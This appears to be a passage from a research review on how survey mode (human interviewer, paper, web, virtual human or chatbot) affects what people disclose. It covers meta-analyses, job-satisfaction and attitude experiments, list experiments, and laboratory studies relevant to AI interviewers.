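By the mid-1990s, researchers had run enough of these experiments to pool them, and the resulting meta-analyses appear to contradict each other. Weisband and Kiesler (1996), in *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms*, combined 39 studies published between 1969 and 1994 and concluded that people disclose more to computers. Richman and colleagues (1999) later found little or no difference, as did Dodou and de Winter (2014) in *Social desirability is the same in offline, online, and paper surveys*. Gnambs and Kaspar (2014) found a modest advantage for computers in *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes*, but later found almost none in *Socially Desirable Responding in Web-Based Questionnaires*.

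Most of the disagreement goes away once the results are sorted by what the computer was compared with and what people were asked to report.

| Review | Comparison | What people reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weisband and Kiesler | Computer against human interview | Personal information of many kinds | 0.62 standard deviations more disclosure |
| Weisband and Kiesler | Computer against paper | Personal information of many kinds | 0.20 standard deviations more disclosure |
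| Tourangeau and Yan | Answering alone against human interview | Illicit drug use | 1.3 times as many reports |
| Tourangeau and Yan | Computer against paper | Attitudes, personality and behaviour together | Small advantage, not significant |
| Gnambs and Kaspar | Computer against paper | Drug use, sex, delinquency, victimisation | 1.19 times as many reports |
| Richman and colleagues | Computer against paper | Personality and social desirability scales | Close to zero |
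| Dodou and de Winter | Computer against paper | Social desirability scales | No difference |
| *Socially Desirable Responding in Web-Based Questionnaires* | Computer against paper | Social desirability, personality and mental health scales | 0.01, close to zero |

Replacing an interviewer with a computer increases disclosure much more than replacing a paper form with one. A difference of 0.62 standard deviations means that the average person at a computer disclosed more than about 73% of the people who talked to an interviewer. For computers against paper, the figure is about 58%, where 50% would mean no difference. The larger estimate comes from only 15 comparisons, some of them with psychiatric or medical patients, who showed bigger effects than other people. Weisband and Kiesler's overall estimate also fell from 0.33 to 0.21 when they removed six outlying studies. There is good evidence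 that people disclose more to a computer than to an interviewer, but 0.62 is probably too high for an ordinary survey of the public.

Among the comparisons with paper, only those that asked about behaviour, rather than using social desirability scales, found a difference between the two modes. A social desirability scale is a list of admirable-sounding statements that hardly anyone could truthfully endorse in full, such as a claim never to have resented doing a favour. Someone who agrees with most of them gets a high score for self-flattery. These claims carry no risk of arrest or scandal, so respondents have little need for a more private mode. People may also believe their own flattering answers, and no mode can remove a bias that the respondent doesn't know about. People who have used cocaine, by contrast, know the true answer and have a reason to conceal it.

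People report slightly more sensitive behaviour on a computer than on paper. Gnambs and Kaspar pooled 460 comparisons from 48 samples, including the adolescent boys and the Minnesota students. They found a ratio of 1.19 (95% confidence interval about 1.11 to 1.28), so a behaviour reported by 10% of people on paper would be reported by about 12% on a computer. The increase was clearest for sexual behaviour, at 1.29, and was not statistically significant for delinquency or for having been a victim of abuse. It was larger for more sensitive behaviours and when people answered individually instead of in groups. Headphones made no detectable difference, which is another reason for caution about the striking headphone results from Cook County.

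### Whether the effect has faded

If people confide in computers because computers are unfamiliar, the effect should shrink as people get used to them. Weisband and Kiesler found signs of this. The average effect was 0.63 in studies published from 1969 to 1982 and significantly smaller in those from 1992 to 1994. The earlier studies included more sensitive questions and more patients, but the effect also declined for sensitive questions alone and for patients alone.

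But familiarity may not be the reason, because students presumably knew computers better than other adults and yet didn't show a smaller effect. Changes in the software are another possible reason. Early programs often prevented people from going back to correct an answer, so some of what looked like candour may have been mistakes that people would have corrected on paper. Later programs looked more like ordinary forms, and may have reminded people that somebody would be evaluating them.

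In Gnambs and Kaspar's American samples, the predicted advantage of computers over paper fell from 1.25 in the early 1990s to 1.08 in 2000, then rose to 1.19 by 2005, which does not fit a steady decline. The year of the survey explained only about 13% of the variation between samples, so this curve may mean little. It also covers only computers against paper, whereas the decline that Weisband and Kiesler found comes from studies comparing computers with either paper forms or human interviewers. Neither review shows that people have become as open with a human interviewer as they are when answering alone.

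More recent trials suggest that people disclose more about sensitive topics when they answer on a computer by themselves than when an interviewer questions them. *The impact of self-interviews on response patterns for sensitive topics* reports a 2015 trial in rural South Africa that randomly assigned 340 people to an interviewer using paper, an interviewer using a computer, a self-interview on a screen, or a self-interview on a screen with sound. People reported more socially undesirable sexual behaviour in the self-interviews, but they also skipped more questions and took longer. Two studies from 2025 found that women reported more violence by their partners when they heard the questions through headphones. The increase was 4 to 7 percentage points in one study and 5 to 18 in the other, which took place in rural Liberia and Malawi. *Privacy, Truth-Telling, and Data Quality* (Medellin, Muñoz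 and Saavedra, 2026) cites both studies and registers a larger trial in Chile.

That trial is to cover 1,260 households around Santiago, with fieldwork planned for June to August 2026, and its registration contains no results. It mainly compares a silent screen with one that has headphones, on questions about sexual orientation, discrimination, violence and self-harm, alongside harmless questions that should reveal careless answering. It also puts four mental health questions to every participant twice, once through an interviewer and once on the device. Asking the same person both ways removes the differences between people that make most mode experiments less precise. However, someone who has just told an interviewer that she isn't anxious may repeat it on the screen to be consistent, so Medellin and colleagues randomise the order. Comparing only first answers would give an ordinary experiment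 with about 630 people in each group, and comparing the two orders would show how much people stick to what they have already said.

### From a fixed questionnaire to a conversation

The computers in these experiments asked each question as written, recorded a key press and went on to the next. They didn't react to admissions or ask follow-up questions. As with an AI interviewer, no human heard the answer as the respondent gave it, and there is good evidence that this makes people more willing to admit embarrassing facts. It is reasonable to expect the same effect from a chatbot that replaces a human interviewer, at least for the first question on a subject.

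Beyond that, the comparison between the laptop and an AI interviewer is weaker. On the laptop, respondents could report cocaine use by pressing one key. An AI interviewer might then ask when this was and what led to it, and people who learn that every admission brings more questions may stop making them. Tourangeau and Smith's experiment with disapproving statements also shows that a few sentences beforehand can change how much an audience matters. A chatbot constantly produces unscripted sentences of this kind when it offers praise or sympathy, or chooses what to pursue.

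Privacy may be weaker too. Gnambs and Kaspar left out studies in which respondents could be identified, because earlier research indicated that the computer's advantage over paper appears only when people are anonymous. Someone who talks to an AI interviewer while logged in to a paid account is not anonymous. A company's promise of confidentiality may persuade some users, but they have to trust the company, which people answering on a shared laptop in 1995 didn't have to do.

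This evidence doesn't show that an AI gets more candid answers than a web form. People also answer a web form alone on a computer, so the form has whatever benefit these experiments found. If people answer an AI more candidly than a form, the cause must be something else, such as better questions.

A chatbot could explain questions that respondents don't understand. *Interviewing adolescent girls about sexual and reproductive health* cites a study in Zimbabwe in which adolescents using headphones sometimes answered questions they hadn't understood because they were embarrassed to ask for help. The Kenyan women who apparently mixed up paying and being paid had the same problem. A chatbot could have checked their odd answers privately. This should make answers to factual questions more accurate, provided the check doesn't suggest which answer is expected.

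The effect is also larger when people have more to hide. In Weisband and Kiesler's review, the advantage of computers was 0.35 standard deviations for sensitive information and 0.16 for other information, such as job satisfaction. The smaller figure is probably the better guide to what an AI interviewer might add when asking people what they want from AI.

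## Surveys of values, satisfaction and preferences under different modes

People's answers about job satisfaction depend on how researchers ask, even though few find the subject as awkward as cocaine use. In Britain in 2024, 14% of workers told a face-to-face interviewer that they were dissatisfied with their job, compared with 23% in a parallel online survey that used the same questionnaire. *Qui pose la question ?* (Guillaud, 2026) takes these figures from a *Financial Times* column by Sarah O'Connor, which also gives the face-to-face result for 2012, 17%. Comparing the two sets of interviews suggests that British workers became slightly more content between 2012 and 2024, whereas comparing the 2012 interviews with the 2024 online survey suggests that they became much less so.

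Francis Green of University College London, who works on the survey, attributes the gap to social desirability bias, because people were sometimes more positive when a person asked the questions. There are no records to check these answers against, as there would be for exam grades, so the gap alone doesn't show which mode is closer to the truth, or even that a true answer exists.

### How much of the job satisfaction gap comes from the sample

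Both figures come from the Skills and Employment Survey, which has followed working life in Britain since 1986. *Skills and Employment Survey 2024* (Butt, Jessop and colleagues, 2025) compares the two versions on 312 questions. The survey did not assign people to modes at random. For the face-to-face version, interviewers visited randomly chosen addresses and interviewed 2,824 people. The online version went to members of a panel who had already agreed to take surveys regularly, and 1,892 of them completed both halves, about a hundred by telephone. People who join panels may be more likely to dislike their jobs.

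Measured differences between the two samples explain little of the difference in answers. Only about 5% of the people originally approached for the panel ended up in the online survey, while 32% of eligible people gave a face-to-face interview. Even so, before the final weighting, the panel was closer than the face-to-face sample to the working population in age, region and education. Butt and colleagues weighted both samples to the same population figures, then controlled for family situation, health, type of contract, working hours and several other characteristics. These controls only reduced the number of questions with a notable difference between the surveys from 233 to 231.

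Controls can't remove unmeasured differences between the samples, but such differences would have to be large to explain the whole gap. Suppose 40% of people with some unmeasured trait are dissatisfied at work, compared with 10% of everyone else, and the mode doesn't affect anyone's answer. For 14% of the interview sample and 23% of the panel to be dissatisfied, people with the trait would have to make up 13% of the interview sample and 43% of the panel, even though the two samples match on age, sex, education and occupation.

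The direction of the differences also suggests that the mode caused them. Before fieldwork, the researchers marked the questions on which they expected people to give an interviewer more positive or more respectable answers. Online respondents were less positive on 81% of these 167 questions, and significantly so on 63%. The opposite difference was significant on only 10%. However, about half of the questions the researchers had considered safe from this effect also showed notable differences, so either interviewers have more influence than the researchers expected or something else contributed. Practice is one possible explanation, since the typical panel member had already completed three of the panel's surveys. The nine-point gap in job satisfaction is unusually large for this survey, in which the average difference was 3.5 points.

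An experiment gives a rough estimate of how much of the gap is due to the mode. In *Experimental Evidence on the Effect of Mixed-Mode Survey Designs on Item Measurement*, Wright, Tomova and colleagues (2026) analyse answers from 1,692 people in England aged 20 to 40 who were randomly assigned to a web questionnaire, a video interview or an in-person interview. Web respondents rated their life satisfaction 0.27 standard deviations lower than those interviewed in person (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.38). If job satisfaction is normally distributed and shifts by the same amount, a survey that found 14% dissatisfied in person would find about 21% on the web (18% to 24% across the confidence interval). The mode would then account for about seven of the nine points, leaving two for differences between the samples and other causes. The mode probably explains most of the gap, although it may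 not affect job satisfaction as it does life satisfaction, and the British survey included workers aged up to 65.

### When an interviewer makes a difference

Most answers in the experiment barely depended on the mode. Only eight of 111 comparisons showed a difference larger than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a small effect. Web respondents reported more symptoms of depression (by 0.25 standard deviations), more anxiety and less trust in others than people interviewed in person. Answers in video interviews were close to those in person, so an interviewer can affect answers without being in the room.

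Random assignment left more men and fewer highly educated people in the in-person group, and Wright and colleagues adjusted for this. Participants had also agreed to a second survey two weeks later, whose mode couldn't have influenced their answers in the first. The researchers compared first-survey answers by the mode of the second survey and found few differences and no pattern in them, which makes it less likely that the main results come from chance differences between the groups.

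People in the in-person group rated their life satisfaction on a computer that the interviewer handed them, rather than aloud. In the experiments on drugs and sex, the same arrangement made people more open. The in-person group's ratings may have been higher because some participants still worried that the interviewer would see the screen. Or talking to a friendly visitor may have put them in a better mood, in which case the higher ratings were accurate at the time.

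Liang and Kumari (2026) reached a different result with a British household panel. They analysed 1,779 people whom the panel had randomly assigned in 2019 to the web, an ordinary interviewer's visit or a nurse's visit. In all three settings, people filled in two standard questionnaires by themselves, one about psychological distress and the other about physical and mental health. They found no significant differences between the settings on either questionnaire.

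This result counts against the idea that a visiting interviewer always makes people present themselves as happier or healthier, but it doesn't show that the effect is zero. Some people did not answer in the mode they were assigned, and correcting for this statistically makes the estimates less precise. For example, the odds of reporting a psychiatric diagnosis were 0.45 times as high on the web as with an ordinary interviewer, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.17 to 1.18, which includes both a very large drop and a small rise. The participants' experience with surveys may also matter, because members of a long-running panel have often answered the same scales before and may have settled on a way of answering them, whereas the people in the other experiment were new recruits.

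### Answers that suit the listener

Attitudes to other people and to politics can shift more between survey modes than ratings of one's own health do. Pew Research Center's *From Telephone to the Web* (2015) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 3,003 members of one American panel to answer 60 questions either to a telephone interviewer or on the web. The median difference between the two groups was 5 percentage points and the largest was 18.

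| Answer | Telephone | Web |
|---|---|---|
| Very satisfied with family life | 62% | 44% |
| Very satisfied with social life | 43% | 29% |
| Very satisfied with local traffic | 28% | 22% |
| Gay and lesbian people face a lot of discrimination | 62% | 48% |
| Black people face a lot of discrimination (white respondents) | 50% | 37% |
| Black people face a lot of discrimination (Black respondents) | 71% | 86% |
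| Very unfavourable view of Hillary Clinton (Republicans) | 36% | 53% |
| Seldom or never attend religious services | 36% | 43% |

People rated their overall happiness no higher by telephone than on the web, so the telephone respondents were not simply more cheerful. Some of them seem to have chosen answers that would please a stranger. Telephone respondents were milder about politicians from the other party. On discrimination against Black people, the answers of white and Black respondents differed between modes in opposite directions, so the gap between the two groups was 21 points by telephone and 49 on the web. The same problem appeared when people were asked whether they had gone without a doctor because of the cost. By telephone, 21% of white respondents and 23% of others said they had, compared with 22% and 40% on the web. A health agency that relied on the telephone version would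 have missed a large inequality, although the figures for these smaller groups have wider margins of error than those for the whole sample.

Wright and colleagues' results are more reassuring about comparisons within a survey. They used their estimates to simulate two large British studies as if everybody had answered on the web, and the relationships between variables changed by an average of only 0.004 standard deviations. But only about 10% to 20% of the people in those studies had been interviewed in person, and the simulation changed each of those people's answers to a given question by the same amount. It therefore couldn't reproduce a result like the American experiment's, where an interviewer shifted two groups' answers in opposite directions.

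Pew Research Center says it can't determine which of its two sets of answers was more accurate. It suspects the web answers were, because surveys that people fill in themselves have generally been more accurate on questions with a known answer, as they were for university grades in *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*. This reasoning is plausible for facts like going without food, but weaker for satisfaction with family life, where people may not be hiding anything.

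### Religion and money

In *Data Collection Mode and Social Desirability Bias in Self-Reported Religious Attendance*, Stanley Presser and Linda Stinson (1998) found that about a third fewer Americans claimed weekly attendance when they filled in a form themselves, or when researchers asked what they had done that day without mentioning religion, than when an interviewer asked the usual question about attendance. Answers to the usual question also showed almost constant attendance over three decades, while the other methods showed a steady decline.

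Later comparisons found smaller or different effects. PRRI's *I Know What You Did Last Sunday* asked one random sample by telephone and another online the same questions. About 30% of the telephone sample said they seldom or never attended services, against 43% of the online sample, according to The Washington Times (2014). That 13-point gap may partly reflect differences between the samples. In the Pew experiment, which drew both groups from one panel, the gap was 7 points. Reported weekly attendance was nearly the same in both modes, and people were equally likely to say religion was very important to them. The interviewer therefore affected how observant some people said they were, but not how important they said religion was. One explanation is that some people who overstate their attendance are sincerely answering whether they are churchgoers rather than how often they attend.

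The amount people say they would pay for something also depends on whether they tell an interviewer or write it on a form. Leggett and colleagues (2003) asked visitors to Fort Sumter, a historic site in South Carolina, how much they would be willing to pay for their visit. Some answered an interviewer and others filled in a form. Stated willingness to pay was about 23% to 29% higher with an interviewer. Visitors did not have to pay the amount they gave, so they could be generous at no expense.

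Mode effects matter in practice for long-running surveys, because a change of mode can look like a change in society. Pew Research Center now does most of its US polling online. The European Values Study, which has tracked Europeans' views on family, religion and politics since 1981, ran web and postal questionnaires alongside its interviews in six countries in its 2017 round. By running modes in parallel, researchers can measure how much a switch between them alters the results.

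### Is there a true answer to recover?

For many preferences, people may not have an answer before they are asked, so a mode effect is not necessarily a bias that distorts an existing answer. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed people pairs of bets with almost the same expected value. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier one gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Many people preferred to play the safer bet but demanded a higher price to sell the riskier one. Of 173 participants, 127 set a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one.

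Nobody had any reason to lie about these bets. The usual explanation is that people don't already have a ranking of the bets and work one out when asked. When asked for a price, they start from the $16 prize and usually adjust downwards by too little, whereas choosing between two bets makes them focus more on the odds. Lichtenstein, Slovic and others later generalised this, arguing that people construct many of their preferences during questioning, so two methods can produce contradictory answers that are both sincere.

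The same could happen with job satisfaction. Suppose a worker can think of ten things about her job, six good and four bad. When someone asks whether she is satisfied, three of them come to mind at random, and she says she is dissatisfied if at least two are bad, which happens one time in three. Now suppose chatting with a pleasant interviewer always brings one of the good things to mind first. She will then say she is dissatisfied only if the other two are both bad, which happens one time in six. In a survey of people like her, the interviewer would halve measured dissatisfaction even if everyone answered honestly.

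The worker's balance of six to four is a fact about her, and both modes provide some evidence of it, so her answers aren't arbitrary. But she has no settled yes or no that exists apart from how she is asked. The web answer isn't necessarily the neutral one, either. If she fills in the form alone after a bad day, she may think mostly of the bad things, and her answer would be no more authentic than the one she gave the visitor.

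Defenders of surveys can reply that core values are more stable than the prices people put on unfamiliar bets. Someone who has prayed every day for forty years knows whether religion matters to them without an interviewer's help. The Pew results support this, since answers about the importance of religion, whether morality requires belief in God, and trust in other people did not differ significantly between telephone and web. But the British experiment found lower trust on the web than in person, by more than 0.2 standard deviations, so the survey mode can affect answers even to a standard question about a basic outlook.

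People with stable values can also be undecided about many specific questions. A woman may have cared about both privacy and convenience all her life without deciding how much of one she would give up for the other. If researchers ask whether privacy matters to her, they will probably get the same answer in any mode. If they ask whether an AI assistant should read her email to save her an hour a week, she may have to work out the answer on the spot. Developers who interview AI users need answers to many questions of the second kind, and the reply about core values doesn't help much with those.

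Concealment and construction probably both contribute to the survey results. Respondents were 6 points more likely to say they were very satisfied with local traffic when asked by telephone. Fear of judgement is unlikely to be the reason, since few people are embarrassed about their local traffic. White and Black respondents' answers shifted in opposite directions, even though both groups heard the same question and options. That is harder to explain unless they were reacting to an audience.

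### Judging candour without a record

Asking people the same question again shows whether they have a settled view. The experiment that Wright and colleagues analysed suits this purpose because its two surveys covered nine combinations of modes, although the second questionnaire was much shorter. Suppose that people who answer twice on the web keep roughly the same order from least to most satisfied. If people who switch to an interviewer also keep that order but all score half a point higher, the mode is adding a constant. If answers agree within each mode but not between them, the modes are measuring somewhat different things. If they don't agree even within a mode, most people probably had no firm opinion. But a retest can't detect people who misrepresent themselves the same way each time, for example by telling every interviewer that they welcome criticism when they don't.

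Behaviour is a better check on him, because researchers can see what he does when somebody criticises him. They could also follow the British workers for two years and see whether the web or the face-to-face answers better predicted who quit. But if everybody rates their job one point higher to an interviewer, their ranking stays the same and the answers predict quitting equally well. This test can therefore show which mode ranks people more accurately, but not whether 14% or 23% is the right level of dissatisfaction. For willingness to pay, researchers can test the level too, by asking some people to pay real money.

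Less self-flattering answers may not be more predictive. Dukanovic and Krpan (2025), in *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring*, compared chatbots that inferred applicants' personalities with conventional personality tests. The chatbots' results showed less social desirability bias but had lower predictive validity. The study matched similar applicants instead of assigning them at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. Still, the result is a reason not to choose a mode only because people boast less in it.

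A *list experiment* hides each person's answer even from the researcher. Suppose that researchers want to know how many people would like an AI to keep a parent company so that they could visit less. They show half of the respondents, chosen at random, four harmless statements and ask only how many apply to them. The other half see the same four statements plus the sensitive one. Then

share who agree = average count with five statements − average count with four

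If the average count is 2.2 with the sensitive statement and 1.9 without it, about 30% of people agree with it. This estimate works if people count honestly and the extra statement doesn't change how they count the other four. Anyone who counts all five reveals that they agree with the sensitive one, so researchers choose harmless statements for the other four that rarely all apply to the same person.

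Running the list in two modes can help show whether people hide their views from an interviewer or form different views during the interview. In the British case, if a face-to-face list put dissatisfaction near 23%, that would suggest people had been hiding it from the interviewer. If the list still gave 14%, concealment would be a poor explanation, and the interview would more likely have changed how people judged their jobs.

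List experiments need very large samples. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1, a list experiment with 1,000 people in each half has a margin of error of about 9 points, as large as the gap it would have to explain. Asking all 2,000 people directly gives a margin of about 2 points, and a list experiment would need about 38,000 people to match it. Few studies could pay for that many interviews by humans, but AI interviewers have already interviewed more people than that. The AI would have to accept the count without asking which statements the person had in mind.

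## Laboratory experiments with virtual interviewers and scripted chatbots

Replacing a human interviewer with a computer removes the face, fixes the wording, and means that nobody hears the answers as people give them. Laboratory researchers have tried to change one of these things at a time, mostly using virtual humans, which are animated characters that talk with people from a screen, or scripted chatbots, which choose replies from a prepared stock. Current language models converse far better than either, so results that depend on how well these systems talked may not apply today. Results that depend only on whether people think a machine is asking are more likely to still apply.

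### Same interviewer, different description

To isolate the effect of what people believe about the interviewer, researchers give everyone a virtual interviewer with the same face, voice and style of questioning. They tell some people, chosen at random, that a program controls it and tell the rest that a person does. Any difference in the answers should then come from that belief.

*It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) used this design with SimSensei, a virtual human for mental health screening. The interview began with small talk, went on to symptoms such as poor sleep, and ended on something pleasant, such as what the person was most proud of. SimSensei nodded, asked follow-up questions and offered sympathy. The researchers recruited 239 adults through Craigslist and told one group that artificial intelligence was holding the conversation. They told the other group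 that the virtual human was "like a puppet", and that a colleague in another room would see and hear them and choose what it said. In both groups, a hidden operator ran some of the interviews and software ran the others.

Participants then filled in questionnaires, including one on how afraid they had been during the interview that the interviewer would notice their shortcomings. People who believed they had talked to a computer averaged 16.5, against 18.6 for those who believed an operator had run the interview. On a social desirability scale, used to measure impression management, the averages were 56.3 and 59.8. Both gaps are a little under 0.4 standard deviations. (The paper gives 0.75 for fear, but its averages don't support that figure.) Whether software or a person actually ran the interview made no difference to either score.

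There was no significant difference on a companion scale for self-deception, which measures flattering beliefs that people sincerely hold about themselves. That makes sense if the description affected what people were willing to show others but not what they thought of themselves. It also suggests that the description may have less effect in interviews about values, where much of the flattery may be sincere.

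The journal version of the study, which Lucas led, added evidence from the interviews themselves. People who thought a computer was interviewing them displayed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose. Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues cite findings of this kind in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* (2026) as a reason to expect openness with chatbots, though they found no sign of it in their own experiment. The sadness result is valuable because it doesn't depend on people's reports of how they felt, but it doesn't show whether they told the truth. USC Today reported that people were "more honest about their symptoms", but the researchers had no medical records to check what people said.

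The experiment is better evidence about the effect of being watched than about the effect of talking to a machine. People in the "puppet" group had to imagine an unseen stranger listening, and one complained that they would have said much more without the people in the other room. Someone who meets a friendly interviewer in person may not feel that way. Someone who talks to a company's AI interviewer may expect staff to read the transcript later, which would put them somewhere between the experiment's two groups.

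Another problem is that Gratch and colleagues excluded anyone who, when asked afterwards, gave the wrong answer about who had controlled the virtual human. This removed at least 55 people, nearly a quarter of those recruited. If anxious people are quicker to believe that somebody is watching them, the people left in the "puppet" group would be more anxious than those left in the computer group, even if the description had no effect on anybody.

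Earlier experiments had found that people's social behaviour could change depending on whether they thought they were talking to a person or a computer. In *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) put 40 psychology students through a mock job interview in which a distorted recording asked ten questions. Half of the students thought they were hearing a person over a poor connection, and half thought they were hearing a computer program. A hidden camera showed that students smiled during 13% of questions from the "person" and 8% of those from the "computer", and filled silences during 47% and 28% respectively. Both groups rated the interviewer much the same. The researchers had coded seven kinds of behaviour but could analyse only these two, so the result is somewhat tentative. In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz also found that people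 behaved more socially in a typed conversation when they thought the other party was a person.

These results count against the idea that people treat computers as social actors, because people should then have responded the same way to the same voice or text whether it was labelled human or computer. They don't show whether the label changes what people disclose, since a student can smile less at a computer and still tell it the same things.

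Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner tested disclosure more directly in 2018. As Ho explains in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*, they asked people to chat about either a worry or their schedule for the day. Every partner was human, but the researchers told some participants that it was a chatbot. People who talked about a worry felt better, more understood and warmer towards their partner than those who talked about their schedule. They benefited equally, and disclosed as much, whether they believed their partner was a chatbot or a person.

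Ho and colleagues used human partners because the chatbots of the time couldn't give good, specific replies to emotional disclosure, so their "chatbot" resembles a current language model more closely than the real chatbots in other studies from that period do. However, the study had only 98 participants, according to *Replika in the Metaverse*. With about 49 people under each label, the margin of error on the difference between labels is about 0.4 standard deviations. The study could therefore have missed an effect as large as the one on fear in the SimSensei experiment.

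Studies that have tested the label again since 2025 give less reason to expect people to be open with machines. Alsaad and colleagues asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with a question about whether they ever saw or heard things that others don't. The script was the same for everyone, but the other party was a chatbot called MindGuideBot, a doctor communicating by computer, or a doctor in the room. Participants expected to feel about equally uninhibited with all three, but their average willingness to disclose was lowest with the chatbot, at 3.85, compared with 4.23 with the doctor on the computer and 4.78 with the doctor in the room.

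The gap between the chatbot and the doctor on the computer was small enough to be due to chance (0.37, 95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.83), so the clearest result is that people preferred to disclose in person. Many participants also seem to have doubted that the doctor on the computer was human. Asked how far they agreed that they had chatted with a machine, participants in the doctor group averaged 5.1 out of 7, compared with 5.9 in the chatbot group. And because the consultation was imaginary, nobody disclosed anything. In the 2025 experiment that Dolan reported, people did talk to a chatbot, and they revealed more when they thought it was a person.

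The results probably differ largely because participants had different beliefs about the human. In the SimSensei experiment, the human was a hidden stranger who could judge participants but not help them. A doctor can help, so patients have a reason to admit even things they are ashamed of. A researcher asking what someone wants from AI offers little help and poses little threat, so whether the interviewer is labelled human or AI may matter less there than in either kind of study. The average effect across nine experiments in the review by Zhou and colleagues was close to zero, which fits that expectation.

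### Giving the machine a face

Designers can also decide how human an AI interviewer looks. Pickard and Roster (2020), in *Using computer automated systems*, randomly assigned 158 students to answer open-ended questions from a recorded voice, a virtual human or a human interviewer. The students rated how much they had disclosed, and trained judges scored the answers. Students disclosed more to the voice than to the two interviewers with faces combined, and disclosure to the virtual human and the real one did not differ significantly. Replacing a person with a machine therefore had no clear benefit when the machine had a face. Because the students answered in their own words, the study resembles an AI interview more closely than the survey experiments in which people pressed a key do.

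*Why do survey respondents disclose more when computers ask the questions?* also found more disclosure to a voice without a face, in a more tightly controlled experiment. All the interviewers, including the human one, had the same person's voice, and the animated faces copied that person's movements. Respondents' comfort during the interview may explain some of the difference in disclosure.

However, the researchers' choice of questions favours the voice. They used the ten on which answers to the voice and to the human interviewer had differed, generally because people disclosed more to the voice. Some of these differences could have arisen because people in the voice group happened to have more to admit, which would also make the voice seem better than the animated faces at eliciting disclosure.

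Other work suggests that a face can make people less open. The review *From robots to chatbots* describes a counselling chatbot that people disclosed less to when it had a visual cue. Gratch and colleagues mention a study by Vardoulakis in which people's answers to a virtual human became more socially desirable over time, while answers to a text system became less so. If that holds more widely, the social pressure from a face doesn't wear off with its novelty, and a single session may understate it.

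Soldiers, by contrast, reported more symptoms of post-traumatic stress to a virtual interviewer than on either an official or an anonymous form. In *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017) studied 29 members of the Colorado National Guard who had just returned from a year in Afghanistan, and analysed 24 of them. The soldiers answered three questions about their symptoms on the official health form, which goes on their military record, and again on an anonymous version. The virtual interviewer then asked about the same symptoms during a longer conversation. A larger sample of serving and former soldiers showed a similar effect that fell just short of statistical significance.

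Fear for their careers could explain why soldiers held back on the official form, but not why they reported less on the anonymous form than in the interview. Lucas and colleagues credit the rapport that the virtual interviewer built. The order of the tasks is another possible reason, since everyone completed the anonymous form before the interview. After reading the three questions and then talking for some time about sleep and other difficulties, a soldier might remember a nightmare that hadn't come to mind earlier. A fair test would have half of the soldiers do the interview first. The interviewer's questions also differed slightly in wording from those on the form. The result still matters for AI interviewers because it is one of the few in this literature where people disclosed more in a conversation than on a private form.

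### Giving it better replies

A chatbot can also seem more human by responding to what people say. Schuetzler, Giboney and colleagues (2018), in *The influence of conversational agent embodiment and conversational relevance*, tested whether this changes what students say about their drinking. They randomly assigned students to a human interviewer, a web survey or one of four chatbots, and analysed 165 who passed attention checks. Two chatbots had an animated face and two didn't. In each pair, one gave relevant replies during the opening small talk and the other gave generic ones. For example, if a student's favourite outdoor activity was swimming, the relevant chatbot replied that water sports were fun and asked how often the student went, while the generic one asked what else the student enjoyed. All four then asked the same questions.

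| Who asked | Drinks in a typical week | Days drunk in the past month |
|---|---|---|
| Human interviewer, face to face | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Chatbot with relevant replies | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Chatbot with generic replies | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| Web survey | 5.4 | 2.5 |

Students reported less drinking to the chatbots that gave relevant replies. The difference was significant for days drunk and a combined measure, but not for weekly drinks alone. The animated face had no significant effect, perhaps because it ran on a loop and didn't react to anything. Answers about exercise and eating fruit and vegetables hardly varied. Schuetzler and colleagues conclude that a more capable chatbot gets less accurate information on sensitive subjects.

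The table can also be read differently. Students who filled in the web survey behind privacy screens reported almost the same number of days drunk as those who talked to the chatbots with relevant replies. Only the students who talked to the generic chatbots stood out, perhaps because the canned replies led them to stop taking the conversation seriously and exaggerate. The figures for weekly drinks fit the researchers' interpretation better, but nobody knows how much these students really drank. Drinking also wasn't very embarrassing for them. Other students at the university had rated how comfortable they would be answering such questions truthfully at 4.7 out of 6, compared with 5.2 for the questions about diet and exercise.

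Still, it is striking that a few lines of small talk might change later answers, because Tourangeau and colleagues found almost no such effect in the web survey that addressed people by name and repeated their answers back to them. In that survey, part of the work they published in full in 2003, 15.3% of people admitted to having used cocaine when the wording was friendly and 14.2% when it was impersonal. They also found no effect on sensitive answers when they compared the most human-like versions with the plainest one.

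Sample size probably explains part of the conflict between the results. The comparison between relevant and generic replies used 114 students. A study of that size will usually miss a difference much below half a standard deviation, and only a fairly large observed difference will reach significance. If many small laboratories look for a weak effect, the ones that find it will therefore tend to overstate it. The web survey had more than 3,000 participants, enough to detect quite a small difference.

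The two studies also made the computer human-like in different ways. One repeated people's answers back to them, such as "you exercise once daily" to someone who had just ticked that box, which takes no understanding. The other made remarks, such as one about water sports, that gave the impression it had understood the answer. People may manage their image only when the computer seems to understand them. The laboratory setting could also matter, but being a student apparently doesn't, because Tourangeau and colleagues found no sign that students in their web sample reacted more strongly to the human touches.

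*Comprehension and engagement in survey interviews with virtual agents* found that people answered more accurately when the virtual interviewer could clarify what a question meant. They also asked these interviewers for help more often and enjoyed the interviews more. When the interviewer's face moved more, people showed more signs of listening, such as murmuring in response, but felt less comfortable. These results help explain why studies of "human-likeness" disagree, since facial movement and an ability to explain questions both count as human-like but have different effects.

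A typed interview with a language model has the second feature but not the first, which looks favourable for factual questions. The older evidence is less reassuring for sensitive questions. If relevant replies do make people guard their image, a language model could have a larger effect than any scripted chatbot did, because its replies can be relevant throughout the interview and not just during the small talk. Some designers also have the chatbot talk about itself to encourage people to open up. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (2026) reports mixed findings on this technique. People shared deeper thoughts and emotions over time with one such chatbot, but in another study the technique failed to create intimacy.

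### Are people polite to the computer that asks?

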